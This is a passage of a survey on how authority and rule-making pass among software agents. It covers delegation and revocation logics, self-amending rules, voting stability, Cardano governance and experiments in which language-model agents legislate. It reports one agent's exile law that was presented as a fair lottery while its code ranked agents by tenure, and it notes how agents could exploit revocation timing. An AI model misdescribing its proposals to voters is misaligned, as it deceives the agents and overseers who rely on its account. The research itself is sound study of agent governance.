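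Limits on competence close some of these gaps. In Boella and van der Torre's model, each authority has a list of matters that its norms may require or permit, so Rex could leave weapons off the Minister's list. But the list restricts only what a norm requires or permits, not the condition under which the norm applies. A Minister with competence over hunting could therefore forbid hunting by anyone who had criticized the Minister. To prevent that, Rex would have to foresee it and issue a permission, or the model would need a second list for conditions.

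### Passing the power on

An officer who manages forty queues may want deputies. *Using Authority Certificates to Create Management Structures* (Firozabadi, Sergot and Bandmann, 2001) describes a framework in which agents receive authority through certificates. Some certificates permit an action, such as reading a file, and others let the holder pass authority to other agents. Such a system has to determine whether a holder can pass on more authority than it has.

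Bandmann, Dam and Firozabadi, in *Constrained Delegation*, start from a case where the holder should pass on something it may not use. Organisation A has sensitive documents and hires organisation B to decide which of A's people may read them. B's staff should not be able to read the documents themselves. A therefore issues a certificate that prescribes the shape of the whole chain, which in simplified notation is

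B₀ B* A

The first holder must belong to B₀, a group in B that A trusts. Any number of B's members may then pass the right along, but the last in line, who is the only one able to use it, must belong to A. The B₀ group might assign the right directly to one of A's departments, or give a colleague in B a certificate that covers only that department. Each holder can narrow the chain's permitted shape but not widen it. Bandmann and colleagues prove that every right the system accepts traces back to one of the original certificates through a chain in which no link is stronger than the one before.

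So under this scheme a holder can never pass on more than it received, but it can pass on a right that it may not exercise. In rule-making, the operator could let agent 1 choose who sets the night rules but bar it from choosing itself, which would make self-serving rules less likely. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, assume instead that anyone who may delegate a right also has it. A practical argument for their assumption is that where rights belong to cryptographic keys, a holder can create a new key and delegate to it, so the bar on choosing itself achieves nothing.

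Bandmann and colleagues avoid this with a central server that checks every attempted delegation against group membership. Their guarantee therefore depends on who controls membership. If B could decide who counts as a member of A, it could enrol its own staff and read everything. Likewise, agent 1 might appoint a copy of itself that its owner had registered under another name.

A longer chain of delegation makes it harder to determine who should answer for a bad rule made at the end of it. *A Logic of Delegation*, by Norman and Reed, treats delegation as a way of transferring responsibility, usually by an act of communication. On this account, one can ask who became responsible for what at each link, and when. A certificate alone shows that agent 3 had authority over the Sunday queue, but not whether agent 1 still had a duty to check how agent 3 used that authority. If responsibility passed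 entirely to the new holder, an operator could escape blame for an unpopular rule by delegating the power to make it.

### Taking the power back

*Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies the ways of withdrawing a right along three dimensions. As Cramer and Casini explain them, propagation is whether the withdrawal also removes the right from people who received it from the person losing it. Dominance is whether that person also loses the same right if someone else granted it. Resilience is whether the withdrawal blocks future grants. Each dimension has two options, which gives eight kinds of revocation.

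How far a revocation propagates matters most for rule-making. Suppose the operator gives agent 1 the power to make rules for all night queues. Agent 1 passes on the power over weekend nights to agent 2, which passes on the power over Sunday nights to agent 3. Agent 2 limits jobs on Saturday nights to twenty minutes, and agent 3 limits jobs on Sunday nights to ten. Agent 1 then revokes agent 2's power. A local revocation affects only agent 2, while a global one also affects agent 3, whose power came from agent 2.

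Hagström and colleagues' scheme concerns access rights and doesn't deal with rules that a holder has made. The simplest extension is to treat a rule as one more thing that its maker has granted. The two kinds of revocation then give these results:

| | Local revocation | Global revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's power over weekend nights | Ends | Ends |
| Agent 3's power over Sunday nights | Continues, now held from agent 1 | Ends |
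| The twenty-minute limit on Saturdays | Stays | Ends |
| The ten-minute limit on Sundays | Stays | Ends |

Cramer and Casini give reasons for using both local and global revocation. If an employee moves to another position, the permissions they granted should stay in place. If an employee has abused the right to grant permissions, it makes sense to delete the ones they granted as well. By the same reasoning, local revocation is appropriate if agent 2's owner has assigned it other work, and global revocation is appropriate if agent 2 has been selling favourable rules.

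Neither global nor local revocation suits rules very well. Global revocation takes away agent 3's powers, though it may have done nothing wrong, and removes both limits at once, though agents with short jobs may have planned around them. Local revocation leaves in force a Saturday limit that somebody may have paid for. Governments usually do something in between. A departing minister's regulations remain in force until a successor changes them. If the server did the same, agents 2 and 3 would lose their powers, and the two limits would stay until agent 1 had reviewed them. If agent 1 repealed a limit, it would also have to decide whether fines already due under it were still payable, which is the choice between abrogation and annulment.

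Dominance can make the effect of a revocation depend on timing. Suppose agent 1 gave the Sunday power to both agent 2 and agent 3, and agent 2 is about to give it to agent 3 too. Agent 1 revokes agent 2's power with the strongest kind of global deletion. Cramer and Casini show that, under Hagström and colleagues' definitions, agent 3 keeps its power if the revocation comes first but loses it if agent 2's grant comes first. An agent that expected to lose its power could exploit this by granting the same power to other officers so that they would lose it too. Cramer and Casini regard the dependence on timing as a flaw and define revocation differently to remove it.

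They also consider abuse of the power to revoke. A gives B a right and gives C the power to revoke other people's rights. C deletes B's right, and A later decides that C cannot be trusted and removes C's power. Under the original scheme, B still has nothing, because the deletion left no record that could be reversed. Cramer and Casini replace such deletions with negative authorizations, which block a right without erasing it. When C loses its power, its blocks lose their effect, and B gets the right back. This matters for any group that gives an officer the power to dismiss other officers, since a rogue officer's first act might be to dismiss its rivals.

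Revocations that stay in force despite later grants can require a lot of computation. If agent 2's power is simply deleted, a friendly agent with the same power can restore it a minute later, so the group may prefer one of these resilient revocations. But officers can then block one another, and the system has to work out whose block counts. *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, by Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, studies the version in which conflicts go in favour of whoever stands earlier in the chain. Like the search for a useful social law, resolving these conflicts can take very long in large cases, which might be a problem for a network with thousands of delegations but not for three officers on a server.

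*Revocation in the privilege calculus* applies the three dimensions to authority certificates, using a logic program that computes which privileges exist after a series of certificates and revocations. Resilience does not apply in that framework. Propagation was straightforward to specify, and dominance could be encoded but left further questions open. The program can determine whether agent 3 still holds its power, but whether agent 3's rules should outlast that power is a separate choice for the designer.

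### Delegation among AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have returned to these problems because people now let AI agents book, buy and write software for them, and those agents hand parts of the work to other agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) defines authenticated delegation as letting an outsider, such as a shop, verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the specific actions it is taking.

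Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, give the most detailed account in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They propose that an agent passing on part of a task should grant only the access that part requires, so that one compromised agent can't endanger the whole chain. Meta-permissions would limit which permissions each agent may grant, because an agent may be good at a task without being able to judge who else is good at it. Such an agent might need an outside verifier to approve the transfer. Each agent would be responsible for overseeing the one it delegates to. If A delegates to B and B to C, B would sign reports on C's work and A would check how well B monitors C.

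Most of these proposals have counterparts in the older literature. For example, the proposal that a delegator grant only part of its own access matches the older rule that no link in a chain may be stronger than the one before. Tomašev and colleagues also propose automatic "circuit breakers". If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, or software detects suspicious behaviour, the system cancels active credentials across the whole delegation chain. This is a global revocation without a human decision, and it suits delegated tasks, where a false alarm usually just stops some work. If the same mechanism removed rules, one false alarm about agent 1 could abolish the night rules at forty sites.

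They also warn about long chains of delegation. They borrow a term from the study of human organizations, "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that an agent carries out without thinking about them. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding at the top can cause harm at the bottom. For example, an officer told to keep waits short might ban long jobs, including the hospital's, and a deputy might enforce the ban without question. They propose building agents that challenge an ambiguous request or ask a human to confirm it, though this loses some of the speed that delegation was meant to provide.

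Other proposals differ in where they record authority:

- *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a term in a contract, and adds chains of delegation to an organization's existing access policies without rewriting them.
- *Provable Authority* (2026) checks an agent's authority against the same organizational record that governs human delegates. It sets limits for each transaction and for the total, and then issues a credential that works only once.
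- *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes the human owner, who remains responsible for an agent, from the delegation, which lets the agent act for a fixed period and which the owner can revoke early.

All this work concerns authority to act, typically to make payments or purchases, access data or complete tasks. Meta-permissions come closest to authority over rules, because an agent that grants a permission changes what another agent may do. But a permission for one agent to read one file is much narrower than a rule that binds everyone in a queue. In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, organizations write the general rules as code, then audit and test the code before any agent starts work. The agents operate under those rules, much like the robots under Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws.

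Some of the safeguards would work for rule-making with little change. A credential could authorize agent 3 only to set time limits of between five and thirty minutes for one queue. Other safeguards are harder to apply to rules than to actions. A payment limit works because each payment uses up part of a budget, but prohibitions have no obvious budget. Expiry dates also work differently. When an agent's authority to buy things expires at midnight, the buying stops. If agent 3's authority over the Sunday queue expires at midnight, the ten-minute limit it set at eleven could bind the other agents indefinitely, unless the credential also gives an expiry date for rules made under it.

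## Can a procedure for changing rules change itself?

Operators, voters, debaters and officers all change rules under some rule of change, and a group may want to change that rule too. Suppose the six agents on the server can change any rule with four votes. After several hasty changes, four of them vote to require five votes. The new rule seems to get its authority from the old rule, which the same vote abolished.

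In 1969 Alf Ross, the jurist who invented the tû-tû islanders, argued that this is logically impossible. Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, sets out the argument as an inference. For the server, it runs:

1. A rule change is valid if at least four agents vote for it, and only then.
2. Four agents have voted that a rule change is valid if at least five agents vote for it, and only then.
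3. Therefore, a rule change is valid if at least five agents vote for it, and only then.

Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other about any change with exactly four votes. The conclusion of a valid deduction cannot contradict one of its premises if the premises are consistent. Ross concluded that the deduction fails and that the old rule cannot make the new one valid. Dropping "and only then" would remove the contradiction, but four votes would still be enough, so the amendment would change nothing.

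Ross's solution was a higher norm that nobody can amend. Roughly, it requires people to obey the authority that the amendment clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. The five-vote rule is then valid because of the higher norm, and no rule has to authorize its own replacement. The philosopher Peter Suber objects in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* that the only reason to believe in this norm is that Ross's theory needs it. The norm also applies only where an amendment clause already exists, so it can't explain how the first one became valid.

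Ross also argued that sentences which refer to themselves are meaningless. For example, it is never clear what "This very statement is false" is about. Hart answered that a clause such as "nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" also refers to other things, which gives it a definite meaning. Ratti reports that almost everyone now rejects Ross's general ban on self-reference.

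### Dates, procedures and acceptance

The main dispute is over the step to line 3. Hart answered an earlier version of the puzzle in "Self-Referring Laws" (1964), arguing that the old and new clauses do not conflict because they cover different periods. Four votes are enough until Tuesday's ballot, and five are needed afterwards.

According to Suber's *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, Ross objected that separate dates only prevent two conflicting laws from being in force together. He argued that the clauses still contradict each other in content, which is why the new one displaces the old. He also held that a conclusion loses its support when someone withdraws a premise, so a repealed clause could not keep supporting its successor.

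Suber thought that a logic with dates could probably remove the contradiction, but in 1990 such logics for norms existed only as sketches. King and colleagues' model of rule versions now provides one. In that model, the old clause has to be in force only when the agents vote. Ross's argument then depends on the claim that a rule lapses when the rule that authorized it lapses, and actual law varies on this. Repealing the statute that set up a court usually dissolves the court, but couples who married under an old marriage act stay married when parliament replaces it. A designer can decide that amendments stay valid after the clause that authorized them is replaced.

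Dates alone do not remove the old clause, though. Ratti objects to Bulygin's version of Hart's reply, in which the two clauses belong to different "momentary constitutions", because it assumes the new clause has replaced the old one. That is true only if the system has a rule that later norms prevail over earlier ones, or if the new clause expressly repeals the old. Without either, Tuesday's vote would leave the agents' rulebook with two incompatible thresholds.

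Suber argues in *Conclusions and Explorations* that a law is valid because the people and officials who live with it accept it as law, so legal change is not deduction from existing rules. Two companies can rewrite the amendment clause in their contract because their agreement gave that clause its force. In *Self-Application*, Suber counts 47 American states that had changed their constitutions' amendment clauses, and finds no court that had struck down such a change for any reason. These changes are a problem for Ross's theory. The theory also requires every valid rule to come from an earlier valid rule, which would mean no legal system could ever have begun.

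Acceptance is harder to identify in a group of programs, but Suber also describes a "procedural model" that suits software well. On this model, an outcome is valid if people correctly followed a valid procedure, even when the outcome undermines the procedure's basis. For example, a court may have jurisdiction only because the defendant is thought to live in the state. If the court finds that the defendant lives elsewhere, its ruling still stands. Similarly, the server's scheduler reads "4" in its settings, counts four votes and replaces the "4" with a "5", without having to derive one number from the other.

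### Nomic, a game of changing the rules

Suber invented Nomic in 1982 to show self-amendment at work. *A Game of Self-Amendment* describes it as a game in which changing the rules is a move. Most of the initial rules regulate rule changes. The one exception is a rule for earning points, which Suber deliberately made boring so that players would soon replace it.

FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, reproduces the start of the rule set for Suber's game Nomic. Rules 101 to 116 are "immutable" and rules 201 to 213 are "mutable". Players can amend an immutable rule only after making it mutable, which Suber calls transmutation. Immutable rules prevail over mutable ones, so players cannot get round them by passing a conflicting mutable rule. Suber writes in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) that players can amend every rule in the game unless they change the rules to prevent it.

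Rule 101 obliges players to obey the rules "then in effect", in their current form. This builds Hart's answer to Ross into the game, since at each turn everyone knows which version applies. Players can repeal even Rule 101. According to *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), Suber included it so that they could, and thought that players who repeal it "deserve what they get". He also thought that a program to track the rules and judge the moves would need rewriting each time the players changed a rule. Artikis avoided this by letting agents choose only from a list.

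### Four ways to build it

Designers of formal systems have dealt with self-amendment in several ways:

| Design | Protection for the amendment procedure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed top level (Artikis) | No member can change the top voting rule | A bad top rule stays until an outsider replaces it |
| Versions in time (King and colleagues) | A change must be valid both before and after it takes effect | Enough votes can still adopt a harmful procedure |
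| Entrenched core (AgentCity) | Agents legislate about tasks but not about legislation | The designer has to choose the core correctly |
| Double threshold | A new threshold must win enough votes under both the old number and the new one | A large majority can still lower the threshold by mistake |

The fixed top level is Ross's unamendable norm, except that a designer has written it, so Suber's complaint that the norm is fictitious doesn't apply. But someone outside the system has to be responsible for its content.

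Under a double threshold, four agents could not impose a five-vote requirement, because five would have to support it. This stops a narrow majority from locking in its rules just before it loses power. It would not have helped agent 2 in Artikis's run, where the proposal to lower the threshold passed with five of six votes.

Suber also describes a "see-saw" method, in which two amendment procedures can each change only the other. The operator might set the number of votes the agents need, while the agents' votes determine when the operator may act. Neither procedure ever amends itself, so Ross's puzzle doesn't arise. But if one company controls both the operator and four of the agents, it can reach almost any arrangement by alternating between the two procedures.

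### Entrenchment that protects itself

An entrenched rule is secure only if the rule that protects it is also hard to change. If removing each agent's guaranteed hour a day takes six votes, but four votes can repeal the six-vote requirement, then in practice four votes are enough to remove the guarantee. Suber discusses the remedy, a self-entrenching clause, in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*. Such a clause also protects its own text, as in "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended."

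Whether a group can entrench a rule permanently depends on what kind of power it has. Hart distinguished two kinds that an all-powerful parliament could have. With "continuing" power, it can pass any law except one that permanently limits its own power. With "self-embracing" power, it can pass that law too, and is then bound by it. If the six agents vote that nobody may ever change the guaranteed hour, the ban is permanent only if their power is self-embracing.

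Suber doubts that any legal ban is permanent, because later generations can stop accepting it. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment, but the constitution that replaced them took effect once nine had ratified it. Software can enforce a ban more strictly than a court, since a program without an amendment function will reject every request, but the owners of the machines can still install a different program.

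### Voting rules that survive their own vote

The economist Semih Koray (2000) called a voting rule self-selective if it picks itself when voters use it to choose among voting rules, with each voter ranking the rules by the outcomes they would produce. Koray showed that, with at least three options, dictatorship is the only rule that treats the options alike, respects unanimous wishes, and is self-selective for all possible preferences.

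Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (2004) considered rules that count every vote equally and differ only in how many votes a motion needs. Such a rule is self-stable if no alternative could win enough votes under it to replace it.

Suppose three agents expect to vote on many proposals. Each has an even chance of liking any proposal, independently of the others, and judges a voting rule by how often it expects to get its way. If a proposal needs all three votes, an agent that dislikes it always gets its way, while an agent that likes it gets its way only if both others like it too, which happens a quarter of the time. Each agent therefore expects to get its way ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 62.5 per cent of the time. If two votes are enough, an agent on either side gets its way when at least one other agent agrees with it, which happens 75 per cent of the time.

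All three agents would therefore vote to replace unanimity with a simple majority, and none would vote to go back. A rule that lets any single agent pass a proposal gives each agent 62.5 per cent, the same as unanimity, so simple majority is self-stable for these three agents. Gafni reports Barberà and Jackson's general result that simple majority is the only stable rule of this type when the same rule governs both ordinary decisions and changes to the rule.

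This looks like good news for democracy, but it depends on considering only rules that treat voters equally. Gafni drops that restriction. The method of his proof, applied to the three agents, gives:

| Who can pass a proposal | Agent 1 gets its way | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two agents | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Agent 1 or agent 2 alone, or any two agents | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Agent 1 alone | 100% | 50% | 50% |

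Agents 1 and 2 do as well under the second rule as under majority voting. If both vote for it, it passes by two votes to one. Agent 1 can then make itself dictator by its own vote, and it will never vote to give up that position. Gafni proves that only a dictatorship is certain to last under these assumptions.

The slide begins when two agents vote for a change that makes no difference to them. If indifferent agents always keep the current rule, majority voting among three survives, but this assumption is not enough to protect it in larger groups. Gafni asks which weighted or simple voting rules survive whatever the voters expect to vote on, provided that they all expect the same. The only ones are dictatorship, a majority vote among three fixed members, and rules under which one member has a veto but needs another member's support. Majority voting among six agents is not one of these, but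 every weighted voting rule is stable under some expectations. Whether the six keep their rule therefore depends on what they expect to vote on, and the theory doesn't predict that they will end up with a dictator.

A separate rule for changing the voting rule can help keep the voting rule stable. If an odd number of agents decide ordinary questions by majority and can change that rule only unanimously, the arrangement is stable whatever proposals they expect, as long as indifferent agents vote to keep it. But no such requirement can preserve a voting rule that every agent wants to replace. Suppose six agents need five votes for ordinary decisions. They form three pairs and expect three equally likely proposals, each supported by a different two of the pairs. Every proposal gets four votes and fails, so each agent gets the outcome it wants only a third of the time. Under a four-vote rule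 it would get that outcome two thirds of the time, so all six would vote to switch.

These voters care only about winning. In an extension, Gafni lets them also value correct decisions, and considers ruling groups of different sizes that decide by majority. If members care only about their share of the spoils, the stable groups have one or two members. If they care only about being right, the whole membership rules, or all but one when the number is even. Dividing up hours on a server is closer to sharing spoils, while the question of which time limit prevents crashes has a right answer. Agents that vote on both may need to protect their voting rule mainly because of the votes on server hours.

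### Cardano's self-amending rules

Some blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together without a central operator, have tried self-amendment with real money at stake. The specification *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* describes three voting bodies. Holders of the currency, ADA, delegate their votes to representatives, whose votes are weighted by the amount of ADA delegated to them. Operators, who run the computers that produce the ledger, also have weighted votes. A constitutional committee, originally of seven members with one vote each, checks that proposals comply with a written constitution.

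| To change | Representatives | Operators | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting thresholds and other governance settings | 67% | no vote | over 67% |
| Network settings | 67% | 51% | over 67% |
| The constitution or its automatic checks | 67% | 51% | over 67% |
| The committee | 67% | 51% | no vote |
| The underlying software | 60% | 51% | over 67% |

A vote can change any of these percentages. Like Nomic, the system makes some changes harder than others but has no level of rules that cannot be changed. The operators' 51 per cent protects the constitution, but oddly the table gives them no vote on the thresholds. Representatives and the committee could therefore change the operators' share without asking them, within whatever limits the automatic checks set.

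A script enforces some of these checks, called guardrails, by rejecting forbidden proposals before voting starts. Others depend on the committee's judgement, such as whether a software upgrade has had a proper security audit. One automatic check caps withdrawals from the common treasury, which held about 1.47 billion ADA, or $235 million, in July 2026. The cap for 2025 was 350 million ADA, and by March 2026 recipients had used 347 million of it. Each withdrawal needs 67 per cent of the representatives' votes and the committee's approval, but representatives set the cap through a type of poll for which the specification gives no fixed threshold. Raising the cap may therefore be easier than approving a withdrawal.

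Software upgrades include something close to acceptance in Suber's sense, because operators still have to install the new version after the vote. The September 2024 upgrade required 70 per cent readiness among operators, and the January 2025 upgrade required operators with 85 per cent of the stake to be ready. If too few install the new version, the ledger continues under the old rules even though the vote was valid.

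High thresholds protect less than they seem to when few people take part. In March 2026, holders had delegated only about 15.7 per cent of circulating ADA for governance, so a 67 per cent majority of the delegated ADA was about 10.5 per cent of circulating ADA. The ten largest representatives controlled 48.7 per cent of the active votes, enough to block any change if they acted together. The top twenty controlled 63.6 per cent, almost enough to meet the representatives' threshold. Holders can switch representatives at almost no cost, but 94 per cent of those who delegated between September 2024 and August 2025 never did.

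The specification reports no attempt to capture the system through a series of rule changes. Gafni cites research that found concentrated power in other blockchain organizations, but this is weaker evidence than an actual attempt would be. In four large organizations, the three or four biggest holders of voting power together could decide almost every vote. In a wider sample, the balance of voting power shifted shortly before more than 14 per cent of decisions. Some of these shifts may have been attempts to buy a result, but people also buy and sell for other reasons.

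Nimrod Talmon and Oghenekaro Elem, who wrote the specification, leave open whether repeated self-amendment reaches stable rules or keeps cycling, and whether anyone can prove that at least one body will always be able to propose a change. Thresholds that rise when turnout falls might make attacks harder, but an attacker might then manipulate turnout. Somebody could also time a proposal for a holiday, when fewer representatives are paying attention. Talmon and Elem suggest notice periods as a possible defence, but these would also delay urgent repairs.

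### How much entrenchment is enough?

Entrenchment gives members time to notice a harmful change and lets them plan around rules that a slim majority can't overturn. But like any high threshold, it also keeps bad rules in place longer, and a veto can even hurt the members who hold it. Gafni gives the example of Britain's Conservative Party, which wanted freer European markets. Under the unanimity rule, any member state could block them, so the party was willing to give up Britain's own veto.

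The right threshold therefore depends on which happens more often, good changes that fail or bad ones that pass. Talmon and Elem propose replaying past Cardano ballots under other thresholds, for instance to see how many of the first fifty successful proposals would have failed at 75 per cent. This is easy to do, but representatives might have voted differently if they had known the threshold was higher. A count of failed proposals also doesn't show whether the group would have been better off without them.

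A better test would compare groups that start with the same members and rules but require different majorities to change the amendment procedure. Each group would face the same shocks, such as a sudden crowd of new agents or a faction trying to take over. The researchers would measure how long jobs waited and whether any agent lost its guaranteed hour. A laboratory could run this experiment on several hundred copies of a simulated server.

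## What language-model agents do when they write their own rules

Researchers have already run simpler rule-making experiments with language-model agents. In Hota and Jokinen's NomicLaw, agents voted on rules but never lived under the ones they chose. In three experiments published in 2026, agents had to live under rules they had written. In a fourth, they drafted constitutions that nobody put into force.

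### Five agents and a shrinking lake

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Gregory Rehm of Meta simulated five agents that fish from one lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that falls short and can't cover the gap from its savings starves and leaves the game for good. After each round the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity:

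next stock = min(capacity, 2 × (stock − total catch))

A full lake can therefore supply half its capacity every round without shrinking. Five agents need 35 units.

After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law in the form of a short program. A law can change catch limits, penalties, savings, the common treasury or the membership of the group. Software runs the proposal on a copy of the world and returns any errors to the agent that proposed it, which has two chances to fix them. The agents then vote on a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, and a simple majority is enough to pass it. An enacted law runs automatically every round until the agents amend or repeal it, but they cannot change the voting procedure.

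Rehm ran eight models five times each, with and without law-making, in three versions of the lake. A run counts as a success if it reaches the last round and nobody has starved, so a group that expels some of its members can still succeed.

| Version | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch (35 needed) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 throughout | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
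| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Ostrom's participation principle predicts the gain under abundance, but the evidence for that gain is weak. If law-making made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 3.5 per cent of the time (p = .035). Rehm ran six such tests, which made a lucky result more likely, and correcting for this raises p to .211. The gain also depends heavily on one model. Four of the nine successes that law-making added in 40 runs came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from no successes to four out of five. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws than without.

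### Why the saving law fails at the vote

Under fatal scarcity, a full lake feeds four agents. The group could survive if it expelled one member early, and the agents did write laws to expel members. Across the three versions they made 2,171 proposals, most of them of four types:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
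| Exile, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile that takes effect only under some later condition | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm calls this a ratification bottleneck, because the agents can draft the law that would save the group but don't make it binding. Some of the votes against exile were sensible, since nobody needed to leave while fish were abundant. But when scarcity was fatal, only 2 of 118 exile laws that named a victim passed.

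Many of the rejected laws were harsher than a full lake required. Of the 118, 91 would have removed two or more agents at once, and one of those 91 passed. Its author, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, proposed to remove four of the five members, including itself. Three of those four voted in favour, and the one agent the law spared voted against. That run was the only one of the 40 to succeed. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked the agents by how long they had been in the game.

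Rehm then tested how the ballot affected the vote. He took a conservation law from one of the runs that included a clause removing an agent if the stock fell below a threshold. He varied the threshold so that the clause took effect either immediately or in a later round. When removal was immediate, the ballot named the agent to be removed, and 8.3 per cent of voters approved. When removal was deferred, the ballot listed no effects, and 54.7 per cent approved. Approval was higher for deferred removal in seven of the eight models.

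These two ballots differ in when the removal happens and in whether voters see a name. Further versions separate these effects. An immediate removal that gave only the number of agents affected received 15.0 per cent approval, while a deferred removal with an added line naming the future victim received 32.6 per cent. Timing and naming both affect approval, and timing seems to have the larger effect.

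Most of the voters had noticed the clause. Two thirds of those voting on the deferred law mentioned the removal when they explained their vote. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full source code, 80 per cent mentioned it. Approval fell from 74.3 to 35.4 per cent, still far above the 4.2 per cent for an immediate removal also shown as full source code.

A good reason to defer a removal is that the crisis may never come. Deferral made exile laws easier to pass but less likely to lead to a removal. In the live runs, the agents enacted 66 deferred laws, and only 24 of them were in runs that later removed anyone, compared with 28 of the 31 laws that named a victim.

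The same problem could arise on the shared server. Suppose an agent proposes that the scheduler drop agent 4's jobs whenever more than fifty jobs are waiting. If only ten are waiting on the day of the vote, a preview of the rule's immediate effects will show no change. Since many useful rules have conditions, a ballot with this kind of preview can leave out the effects voters most need to see.

### One sentence on the ballot, or no ballot at all

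Rehm also kept a simple exile law fixed and added short notes to the voters' instructions. Without a note, 34 per cent of agents under fatal scarcity accepted their own removal. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and an instruction to pursue their own interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. Approval of removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when a note required a documented violation and a prior warning, but by only 10 points when a note stated that the removed agent would not survive.

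Abolishing the vote did not solve the problem, which suggests that voting was not the only cause. When Rehm let one agent enact laws alone under fatal scarcity, six of 40 runs succeeded, compared with one under majority voting, but the difference is not statistically significant. The lone legislator also enacted slightly fewer laws than the voters had.

Two other changes did better, with 11 successes out of 40 each. The first allowed the agents to reason at length before they proposed and voted. They then passed 62 per cent of their proposals, up from 24 per cent, and all 11 successes involved removing members. The second started the game with 100 units of fish in the treasury, which the agents could share out only by passing a law. That is enough to feed one agent for all 12 rounds, while the lake feeds the other four. Ten of the 11 successful groups with a treasury kept all their members.

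The result on reasoning conflicts with *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which reports that reasoning models become free-riders in games about contributing to a common pool. Differences in how the two games enforce rules may explain the conflict. In the lake game, agents by default lose any catch above an enacted limit, so they gain little by breaking it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents choose each round whether to join a group that allows sanctions, and members must pay for any punishment they hand out.

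### Rules by vote against rules from a search

In Rehm's experiment, the one agent that made the rules also fished. *Internal vs. External*, by Hershraj Niranjani, Ujwal Kumar and Phan Xuan Tan, compares rules that agents make for themselves with rules that come from outside. Groups of six agents played three games, one about gathering materials and building, one about trading, and one about contributing to a common pool. Every ten turns, an overseer removed the agent with the worst record.

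Some groups of agents had no rules. Others started with none, but every ten turns each agent could propose two amendments, which needed a simple majority to pass. The remaining groups received a fixed set of rules from a search method developed in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026). In this method, a language model writes and revises sets of rules, and software tests them in simulated games and keeps those that score well.

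In the pool game, each agent receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to put in. The pool grows by half, and all surviving players share it equally. With six players, each contributed token returns a quarter of a token to every player, so the group gains half a token and the giver loses three quarters of one. Niranjani and colleagues later reran the game under the same imposed rules, once with a pool that stayed the same size and once with a pool that lost a quarter of its value.

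The scores combine productivity, survival and conflict, with a maximum of about 0.6. Each figure is the average of ten runs.

| Game | No rules | Rules by vote | Imposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering and building | .257 | .319 | .458 |
| Trading | .429 | .419 | .438 |
| Pool grows by half | .336 | .376 | .472 |
| Pool keeps its value | .422 | .465 | .475 |
| Pool loses a quarter | .513 | .536 | .477 |

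Imposed rules did clearly better in the building game and in the original pool game, the two that depend on collective effort. No difference in trading was statistically significant. When the pool lost value, the imposed rules came last, because they told every agent to contribute ten tokens per round and each contribution now destroyed wealth. The voting groups could see how the pool behaved and wrote rules to suit it. (The scores are comparable only within a row. The formula divides each group's wealth by what full contribution would earn, so a group that always contributes everything scores about the same in each version.)

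This supports both sides of the dispute over who should make the rules. An outside designer who can test many rules in advance may find better ones, but those rules may become harmful if conditions change and nobody inside the institution can amend them. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with the rules found by search and letting the agents amend them, but they have not tested this.

The comparison somewhat favored the search, which received the exact scoring formula and could try out rules in complete games before the experiment began. The voting groups began without rules and held only four ballots in the 40-turn games. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. They voted without debate, so the experiment does not test whether argument improves rules.

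### The missing punishment

None of the 30 voting groups proposed costly punishment, in which an agent gives up something of its own to make another worse off. The search did find it, and one of the imposed rules for the pool game required agents to spend a token to make anyone who had contributed less than ten lose three tokens. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members, and that this explains much of the difference in performance.

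The evidence for that explanation is weak. In 29 of the 30 groups, the agents adopted some kind of penalty, such as a 5 per cent cut for contributing too little, but they gave no agent the job of imposing it. Nothing in the simulation carried out these penalties, so each agent read the rule and decided whether to comply. The agents also may not have had punishment in mind when they drafted amendments, because the standard prompt did not mention it, whereas the search's instructions described it in detail.

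It is also unclear whether punishment produced the higher scores. Niranjani and colleagues report that nobody spent tokens on punishment in any run of the pool game. Under the imposed rules, the scores match what agents would earn by contributing everything in nearly every round, so the instruction to contribute ten tokens may have been enough. They would have to rerun the game without the punishment rule to find out whether the threat mattered.

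The reported zeros may also be wrong for the groups without rules. When the pool keeps its value, contributions cannot change the group's total wealth, yet these groups ended up about 13 per cent poorer than the groups with imposed rules. Punishment is the only other action in the game that affects wealth, so some of these agents were probably punishing each other. If so, the imposed rules helped partly by leaving agents with nothing to punish.

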